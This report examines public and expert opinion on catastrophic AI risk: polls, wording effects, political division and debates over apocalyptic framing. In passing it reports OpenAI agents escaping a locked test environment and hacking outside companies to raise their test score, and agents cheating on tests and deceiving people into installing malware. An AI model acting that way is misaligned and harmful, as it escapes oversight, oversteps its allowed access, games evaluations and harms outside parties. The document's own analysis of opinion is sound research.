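# Public concern about AI catastrophe: its rise, its political division and the effects of apocalyptic framing

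## What is claimed about alarm, political division and stalled laws

Since early 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have warned in public that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and some of them believe it could kill everyone. Such warnings used to circulate mostly among specialists, but senators now repeat them, and pollsters find that much of the public worries too. People disagree about the danger, and now also about whether talk of human extinction helps bring AI under control or instead frightens people, splits them by party and stalls legislation.

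Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or larger, through misuse (such as building a biological weapon with a model's help), accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which the harm would end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future. An AI-assisted attack that killed ten million people would be catastrophic but not existential, and a person can reasonably think such a catastrophe is likely without believing that AI will end humanity.

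Framing means choosing which aspect of a subject to emphasize. Apocalyptic framing presents AI mainly as a threat to human survival. A warning of extinction counts as apocalyptic framing even if it is well supported. Concrete-harm framing emphasizes harms from AI that people can already picture, such as lost jobs or harm to children.

The remaining terms come from the study of politics. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, whatever their opinion on it. Someone can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and still vote on the price of groceries. Issue polarisation is growing distance between political groups in their views on one issue. It differs from affective polarisation, which is dislike of the other party and its supporters, because Democrats and Republicans can detest each other and still agree about AI. A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders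 that tells supporters which side of an issue is theirs. Policy gridlock is failure to pass laws on an issue although many people and politicians want action, so the absence of a law that hardly any legislator wants doesn't count as gridlock.

### The main warnings since 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) came first, on 22 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. Its signatories, 31,810 by the institute's later count, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If that could not happen quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They cited propaganda and lost jobs alongside loss of control of civilisation as dangers.

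At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google. *Heed the warning signs?*, an Associated Press story in The Christian Science Monitor, reports his explanation that he could not talk freely about safety while Google paid him. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the "risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but Meta's leaders did not.

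Governments used milder words at the summit the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, which included 28 countries, among them China and the United States, and the European Union. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not use the word "extinction".

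The best-known book on AI catastrophe, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out on 16 September 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the danger for two decades, and they call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That autumn the Future of Life Institute began collecting signatures for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. More than 134,000 people have signed.

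The warnings of 2026 followed an actual incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading proponent of fast development, conceded afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, this time including Meta's chief scientist, signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

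On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years in research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic. His posts accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Gambling with our lives*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. People in the field call such an estimate a P(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated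 exit or mass statement from the leading laboratories since 2023.

### The disputed claim, link by link

Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel, argued in RealClearWorld in February 2026 that catastrophic language makes citizens feel helpless, and that Congress cannot write effective laws while witnesses swing between predicting a cure for cancer and predicting that everyone will die. He described the harm as "measurable" but did not provide any measurements.

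Set out in full, the claim is a chain of four links:

1. Alarming messages raise worry.
2. One political side takes up the worry as its own.
3. That division blocks laws.
4. Calmer or more concrete messages would do better.

Buccino barely mentions political parties, so in his version public fear leads directly to bad lawmaking. The version with all four links is more interesting because any one link can be false even if the others are true.

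The claim that alarming messages raise worry needs testing, because people can dismiss a warning as science fiction, or may already be as worried as they are going to get. An experiment would provide good evidence if people randomly assigned to read an extinction warning became more worried than people who read something else, and stayed more worried for weeks. The link would look weak if the two groups gave similar answers. It would also look weak if worry rose just as fast among people who had never seen the warnings, since events such as the use of AI at work or a break-in by AI agents would then be the more likely cause.

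The second link, from alarm to political division, requires the gap in worry between the parties to widen as alarm grows. Suppose that half of Democrats and half of Republicans worry about an AI catastrophe one year. If 65% of each worry three years later, worry has risen but issue polarisation hasn't changed. If the later figures are 75% and 55%, a gap of 20 points has opened, which gives the link some support. But a party cue could open the same gap, for instance if a president told supporters that fast AI development is how America beats China. Stronger evidence would be a gap that widens more among people who have heard the warnings, or an experiment in which the same warning moves the two parties' supporters further apart.

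The reaction to Coxon does not fit the link well. Lichtenberg reported that within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", while Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. However, the reactions of two senators do not show how voters reacted, and people who agree about a danger may still disagree about the remedy. Cruz had earlier said that regulation would set the United States behind China, a remark Soares quoted in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*.

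Good evidence that division blocks laws would be bills that began with broad support and died on party-line votes, preferably with legislators on record as objecting to the alarm. It would also help to find similar bills that passed when promoted without alarm. A bill that failed inside a single party would count against the link. One example is California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which a Democratic governor vetoed in 2024 after a Democratic legislature had passed it. The laws that some states passed amid the alarm also count against the link. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three such laws call the recent incidents a "warning shot". Lobbying, fear of losing to China and the ordinary slowness of Congress could also explain why other laws did not pass.

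The fourth link could hold even if the two before it failed. Researchers could test it by giving comparable groups an apocalyptic message, a calmer one or a concrete one, then measuring support for a particular law or willingness to contact a representative, rather than worry alone. Calmness and concreteness need separate tests, since an angry speech about chatbots and children is concrete but not calm. If the apocalyptic message did as well as the others among supporters of both parties, the link would fail. The meaning of "better" is also unsettled, because the people in this dispute want quite different things.

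### Who holds what

MIRI wants a worldwide halt, and its communications are meant to help bring one about. In its published strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for stating the danger in full. First, other groups already do the diplomatic work, and many of their staff privately agree with MIRI but say something weaker in public. Second, audiences are numb to political talk and notice when someone is managing them. Third, legislators will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that misaligned superhuman AI "will kill everyone, including their children". MIRI accepts that it may receive fewer invitations in the short term. It would consider a gentler message a failure if the result were only an annual reporting requirement.

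Soares applied that reasoning to SB 1047. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it had been slightly too controversial and should have been milder. Soares concluded that politicians had seen the bill as ordinary industry regulation, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the episode could not settle the disagreement. His newer evidence is the advance praise for the book. Of seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is encouraging for MIRI, but people who agree to read a book for endorsement are far from representative of Congress, and Soares grants that the sample is partly filtered.

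Others regard the warnings as a technology panic. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but argue that frightening rhetoric crowds out deliberation and leads policymakers to adopt harsh rules that could block useful inventions. They also suspect that companies call their technology dangerous to advertise its power, and that nonprofits use the danger to raise money. Huamani reported that Coxon denied his own warning was a "marketing stunt". The paper also cites interviews with some early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect the letter's apocalyptic scenarios to happen.

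This camp often sounds allied with the people who blame alarm for gridlock, but it expects alarm to produce too much law, while they expect too little. The same message can hardly both rush a legislature into passing a bill and stop it from passing that bill. As evidence that alarm rushes legislators, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues point to a rise in AI-related bills from over 90 by midsummer 2023 to nearly 600 by April 2024. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and AI was spreading quickly in those months regardless of warnings about extinction.

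Other critics want more regulation, but aimed at harms AI already causes. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the extinction statement a media stunt that "takes the focus away from the actual harms being done, now". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit, told the Associated Press in 2023 that those harms fall unevenly and deepen existing inequality. Their argument assumes that attention to one risk reduces attention to others, which experimenters have since tested. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared this camp with MIRI and with accelerationists, who want AI development freed from regulation. They concluded that each camp can narrow the range of policies that seem possible. Believers in extinction risk push for central control, accelerationists reject rules, and some critics of present harms treat reform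 as futile. The study read one manifesto-like text per camp, so it could compare the arguments but not measure their effect on any government.

Some people who share the worry about catastrophe would talk about it differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* calls them incrementalists. They think a moderate tone preserves relationships with universities, industry and government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the extinction statement and "Pacing the Frontier", but has also rejected "quasi-religious" thinking about AI risk and asked for sober, fact-based analysis. The state sponsors begin with concrete harms, describing AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software, and only then turn to the systems that keep society running.

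Soares thinks this caution misjudges the listeners. He describes a dinner where the boldest thing a guest would say to an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping everyone out was the bigger worry. The story is about only one official, and Soares has a book to promote. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer is probably fairer to both sides, observing that each honestly believes its position and also thinks its own message is better public relations.

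### What polls, experiments and records can show about cause

Opinion polls that repeat the same question can show whether worry has risen and whether the parties have moved apart. They are poor at explaining why, because so much changes at once. In the summer of 2026 alone, Americans heard about escaped AI agents, fought over data centres in their towns and read Coxon's posts. Survey experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning who sees which message, so any difference in the answers must come from the message or from chance. But they usually measure the effect of one short text a few minutes after people read it, with no opponent answering it and no party leader taking a side, and the results may not carry over to a legislature. Historical records cover actual votes and stated reasons in the order they happened, but there are few cases and each has many causes. Nobody can rerun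 SB 1047 with a blunter message, so Soares and the friend who helped draft the bill could both keep their earlier views after the veto.

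## Opinion polls on how many people worry and how that has changed

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but few of the results can show whether worry has grown. Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, found that comparable opinion data on AI are rare and that most surveys describe a single point in time. When a headline says that most Americans now fear AI, fear may have risen, or the poll may simply be the first to ask the question.

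Polls on AI catastrophe also measure four different things. Worry is how concerned someone feels. Judged likelihood is whether they expect the catastrophe to happen. Spontaneous mention is whether they bring up AI when asked an open question, such as what could end humanity. Priority is whether they rank AI among the issues they most want politicians to handle, which is the usual way to measure salience. Someone may worry about an AI catastrophe but consider it unlikely and never think about AI when voting.

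Even a simple question about worry can be read in two ways. When asked how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race, some people answer based on how likely they think it is, and others based on how terrible it would be. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of extinction could honestly answer "very concerned" or "not very concerned".

### Why three polls in 2026 found 27%, 63% and 73%

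The online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, and 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, Public First polled 2,064 adults on behalf of Politico and found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, with 17% calling it almost certain, 20% seeing a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

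Between the first poll and the other two, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Measured fear nearly tripled over that summer, but most of the increase probably comes from differences between the polls' questions.

People who answered "moderate" account for 26 of the 36 points between 27% and 63%. Many of them probably don't expect extinction, since someone who sees a 5% chance of it could reasonably call the risk moderate. Without them, 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty, which is a closer match for The Argument's "likely". The other ten points could be an effect of the summer's events. They could also come from the wording, since a risk can be significant without being likely, or from the samples, since The Argument polled registered voters and Politico polled all adults.

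Quinnipiac's 73% depends heavily on the word "could". Two YouGov polls from 2023 show how much that word can matter. In April, 46% of Americans were concerned that AI *will* cause the end of the human race. In August, about three-quarters of registered voters in both parties said that AI *could* someday threaten humanity's existence, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's summary of the results. The August question asked what people believed rather than how concerned they were, and the extinction statement had come out between the two polls. Still, a real jump of nearly 30 points in four months seems unlikely, especially as the "will cause" question didn't come anywhere near 75% over the next three years. Since a "could" question scored about as high in 2023 as Quinnipiac's did in 2026, the 73% is weak evidence that worry has risen.

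The answers offered also affect the results. When YouGov (2026) repeated its "will cause" question in the spring, 45% were concerned and 18% picked "not sure". Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers normally read out four levels of concern and record "don't know" only if people volunteer it. Only about 2% gave no answer on human survival. If YouGov's unsure respondents had split the same way as everyone else, its 45% would have been about 54%. On that rough calculation, the "not sure" option accounts for a third of the gap between the two pollsters, and the different wording and the five months between the polls must account for the rest.

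Many people may also express the same unease whatever danger the pollster mentions. Quinnipiac University Poll's earlier *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI in general, without mentioning human survival, and 38% were very concerned. Six months later, 38% were very concerned about human survival. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the September answer as a considered judgment about extinction.

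Questions about likelihood can produce nearly the same figures as questions about concern. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 46% were concerned about it. "Somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give, particularly when the question doesn't specify a date. When the same poll asked about humanity ending from any cause, only 18% thought it at least somewhat likely within ten years, but 51% did within a thousand. People who say AI will probably cause extinction could therefore be thinking of their own lifetimes or of many centuries from now.

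### YouGov's redesigned question and the other ways humanity might end

YouGov first asked Americans about extinction by AI in early April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. Of the 20,810 adults it polled, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Critics on social media and in the press thought the poll had put the idea into people's heads. Just before the extinction question, YouGov had asked respondents whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause, and the wording of the pause question included "profound risks to society and humanity".

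In response to the criticism, the pollsters ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. They dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the extinction question. The new poll began by asking how likely humanity was to end for any reason, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who called extinction by AI impossible weren't asked how concerned they were. This time, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. The total of 46% was the same as in the first poll, so its questions had apparently not inflated concern.

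At 46%, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Two-thirds of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many were about world war. Pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also ranked above AI. Alien invasion came last, at 25%. One person in ten was concerned about all nine causes, so some of the concern about AI probably comes from people who will say they are "somewhat concerned" about nearly any disaster on a list.

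The results weren't entirely logical either. When the pollsters asked about human extinction before mentioning any cause, 43% were concerned. More people were concerned about nuclear extinction, even though it is only one kind of human extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than the broader category it belongs to. A named cause gives people something to picture, so questions that name AI will tend to produce more worry than questions that don't.

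Fewer people name AI when a poll makes them choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34% and AI 16%. Alien invasion fell to 2%. Six weeks earlier, 43% had been concerned about AI ending the human race. Both results can be right, since people can be concerned about AI but consider three other causes more likely.

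Wording has less influence on some questions. In the second April 2023 poll, the researchers randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% without any arguments, 61% when the question described the open letter and 60% when it also quoted the letter's critics. Only about a third of the 1,000 people heard each version, so those figures are too close to tell apart. The version that described the letter had drawn 69% support in the first poll a few days earlier. Since identical wording gave results eight points apart, small differences between separate polls deserve little attention.

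### What repeated questions show from 2021 to 2026

Several organizations have asked identically worded questions for years. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked six times since November 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of existential risk ("xrisk"), reports five rounds of an open question in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The question asks people to list the three events they think are most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The table shows these two series alongside YouGov's question about the end of the human race.

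| Pollster | Measure | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | – | 46% (April) | 36% (Nov.–Dec.) | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 45% (March–April) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (Dec.) | 52% (July–Aug.) | 51% (Aug.) | 50% (June) | 52% (June) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Names AI unprompted as an extinction risk | 7% (Dec.) | 12% (April) | 15% (April) | 24% (Dec.) | 34% (Aug.) |

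General worry about AI jumped in 2023 and did not rise in 2024. Worry about extinction had fallen by the end of 2024, but in spring 2026 it was back at its spring 2023 level. The only group in the table that clearly grew in 2026 was people who bring up AI unprompted.

The low point of 36% comes from a YouGov poll of 1,110 adults reported by MarketingProfs, a trade publication. YouGov (2025) then found 37% in March and 43% in June. The June 2025 and spring 2026 polls each had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about four points, so two polls of that size have to differ by five or six points before the difference is likely to reflect more than sampling error. The drop from 46% to 36% and the rise from 36% to 45% are both large enough, but the most recent change, from 43% to 45%, could be sampling error.

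YouGov first asked about extinction when the pause letter was in the news, so there is no earlier reading for comparison. If the letter had already raised worry, then 46% was a temporary peak, and worry later fell as the news moved on. That would fit the claim that alarming messages raise worry, but it would also mean that the effect wears off.

Gallup (2026) found a similar dip with a broader question. The share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. In 2026, 52% thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good, a smaller share than before.

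All of the increase in Pew's series came between December 2022 and early August 2023, when the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT came out weeks before the first of those polls, and the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared before the second, so we can't tell from the timing how much of the rise came from the warnings and how much from people encountering the technology itself. Every reading since has been between 50% and 52%. The latest poll had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of under two points.

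Although the total stayed flat, opinion shifted within age groups. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, broke the answers down by age. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. The two changes nearly cancel out. The question also can't measure growing fear among people who were already more concerned than excited, because it offers no stronger answer.

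Pew's question is a poor substitute for one about catastrophe, because older Americans' concerns about AI in daily life are mostly not about human extinction. In 2023 people over 65 were the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 61%, and adults under 30 were the least likely. But YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those 65 and older. Frequent users of AI tools were also more worried about extinction than people who never used them (63% compared with 37%).

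Opinion of AI also soured in ways that had little to do with extinction. This happened before the incidents of summer 2026, so escaped agents and Coxon's resignation can't have caused it. In YouGov's polls, the share who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, and was 46% in spring 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Worry about jobs is a more promising explanation. The share of Americans who think AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, according to McClain and Park, and Quinnipiac found a steeper rise, from 56% to 70% in under a year.

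Awareness has risen in every Existential Risk Observatory survey, and fastest in the most recent period. It grew by nine points in the 20 months to December 2025, then by ten in the next eight months, roughly the monthly pace that followed the release of ChatGPT. The Observatory suspects the causes are faster AI progress, the summer's rogue agents and the media attention both received.

Each round had about 300 participants, whom the Observatory found through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The margin of error is about five points, so the increase from 24% to 34% is probably real but the one from 12% to 15% may not be. The Observatory warns that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% is not very meaningful alone. The percentages are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the participants are probably more interested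 in AI than most Americans. Only 16% of YouGov's respondents picked AI from a list in August 2025, even though a list usually jogs people's memories. Four months later, 24% of the Prolific participants named it without any help. That difference doesn't matter much for the trend, provided Prolific attracted the same sort of people each time.

More people now connect AI with extinction, but the Observatory's question doesn't measure how many of them worry about it. A participant who lists AI third, behind an asteroid and nuclear war, counts as aware even if she finds all three far-fetched.

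### What changed after the summer of 2026

Most of the polls that followed the July disclosure and Coxon's September resignation asked new questions, so they measure opinion at the time but can't show how it has changed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas YouGov uses volunteers and weights their answers to match the population. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

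Fewer people are sure what to do about it. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many people seem to prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one, and some of them seem to choose a pause when the alternative is continued development. Advocates and opponents of a halt can therefore both cite accurate figures that favour their position.

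In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, which suggests that opinion changed little over the summer. But the question was about everyday life, and someone who fears rogue agents can still find a chatbot useful at work.

Worry about extinction itself had probably risen by September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern was 19 points above its 2023 level among liberals and had barely changed among conservatives, so the national total should be higher than the 46% of 2023 unless moderates had become much less worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, also suggests a rise. Concern about AI's impact grew in Britain too, judging by YouGov's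 *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which appeared after a week of warnings that month.

Fear of extinction probably stayed roughly level from 2023 to the spring of 2026, apart from the dip, and then rose modestly during the summer or early autumn. The repeated questions do not support the near-tripling that the three headline figures suggest.

It is harder to tell whether the increase lasted. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, regularly asks Americans whether they view AI favourably. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 42% had a favourable view in September and 51% an unfavourable one. By the first days of October they were almost evenly split, at 46% to 45%. Opinion had dropped steeply between December and September, so this was a partial recovery within a few weeks of the worst headlines.

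Dislike of AI eased in October, when 46% viewed it favourably, but that figure doesn't show whether people still feared extinction. Favourability measures how much people like AI, and someone can warm to a useful product without becoming less worried that it might one day get out of control. The same October survey found more Americans anxious than hopeful about the technology. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, six points more than in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less.

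### Why people who expect extinction rarely make it a priority

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. That is about 7% of those who expect extinction, barely higher than the 6% among all voters. Rounding makes the 7% uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have almost no effect on whether a voter ranks AI as a top issue.

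Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. Other polls fit that quite well. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but only 28% expected one on their own lives. Quinnipiac found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 30% of workers were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. That 30% was up from 21% a year earlier, so the danger may be starting to seem less theoretical to workers.

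Another explanation is that some of the 27% don't really believe their answer. It is easy to say "likely" to a pollster, and a person who truly expected to die would presumably care more about that than about the price of petrol. This is probably partly true, given how many Americans say they worry about aliens when a pollster brings them up. But people often neglect dangers they sincerely believe in, especially distant ones and ones they feel unable to do anything about. The Argument's question didn't say when extinction would happen, so a voter could expect it in 200 years and still sensibly base their vote on rent.

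Limiting people to two issues also has a large effect. When AP-NORC let people rate each government goal separately, about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Americans support AI safety by large margins when they can support everything at once, but most choose something else when they have to give something up for it, such as a place on a short list. For a legislator deciding how to spend limited time, the 6% figure is probably more useful than the 91%.

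People worry more about other effects of AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending the human race. For the 15 other possible consequences in the poll, that share ranged from 37%, for the reinforcement of social biases, to 63%, for misleading fake video and audio. In September, Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so by themselves. Humans were the greater worry for 52% and AI agents for 33%, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies only two months earlier.

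Some people may worry less because they distrust those giving the warnings. About half of the Americans in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, several of whom are among the best-known people to have issued such warnings.

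Still, the share of people who call AI a priority has changed more, in relative terms, than any other measure. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in Navigator's September poll, more than double the share in December 2025. Some of that interest may be in data centres, since opposition to building them locally had also jumped. The 16% can't be compared with The Argument's 6% in June, because the two pollsters asked different questions of different people. The comparison with December is sound, and in October Navigator again found more people wanting the president and Congress to make AI a priority. Cost of living and jobs remained much higher priorities.

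Attention to an issue can also grow suddenly. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed The Argument's results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis for attention to AI to grow like this.

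## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

Politicians and journalists often turn to people who study AI to judge whether the public's fears are justified. Surveys have found that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad, but that only 3% name existential risk as their main worry. These figures seem to contradict each other, but both are roughly right, though people often misquote them.

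### What machine-learning researchers answered in 2016, 2022 and 2023

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has run nearly the same survey several times. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group contacted researchers in 2016 and 2022 who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 738 people responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from autumn 2023, which expanded the pool to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of the people contacted.

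In 2023 the team asked about the worst outcomes in two ways. In one question, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This second question had three wordings, which the team assigned at random.

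| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

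The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. On the direct questions in 2023, between 41% and 51% gave a chance of 10% or more, depending on the wording. *2022 AI expert survey results* reports that a different team found a median of 2% in 2019 with a similar but not identical question.

ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, and AI researchers almost certainly knew about them. Researchers' combined forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, but their estimates of the chance of extinction barely changed. This is some evidence against the claim that alarming messages raise worry, though the warnings may have contained little that was new to researchers. A small rise could also have gone unnoticed, because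 only about 150 people answered each direct question in 2022.

Support for safety work grew among AI researchers. In the 2016 survey, 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, a figure cited in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). By 2023, the share was 70%.

The group ran a fourth round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, still listed those results as "coming soon".

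### How the same answers yield both 5% and 16%

The P(doom) reported for AI researchers as a group depends heavily on which average is used. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 40 and 80% (these numbers are invented). The median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 5%. The mean is 15.8%, and the two most pessimistic researchers account for 12 points of it. Four of the ten give 10% or more. The real answers have much the same shape, so one writer can correctly report that the typical researcher gives 5% and another that the average is 16%. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (Grace, 2023) shows every respondent's answer from the 2022 survey, which is more informative than either average.

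The wording of the question also affects the answers. Loss of control is only one way future AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet respondents asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, twice that of respondents asked about AI advances in general. YouGov's respondents made the same mistake when they worried more about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general. Researchers were also inconsistent about dates, expecting machines to outperform humans at every *task* by 2047 but at every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

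Grace and colleagues cite an experiment with a more extreme result. Karger and others asked college graduates to estimate existential risk from AI, and first gave some of them examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. That group answered in the form "1 in X" and gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did. If AI researchers respond similarly, their 5% might only mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. The reply is reasonable, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on the difference between 5% and 2%.

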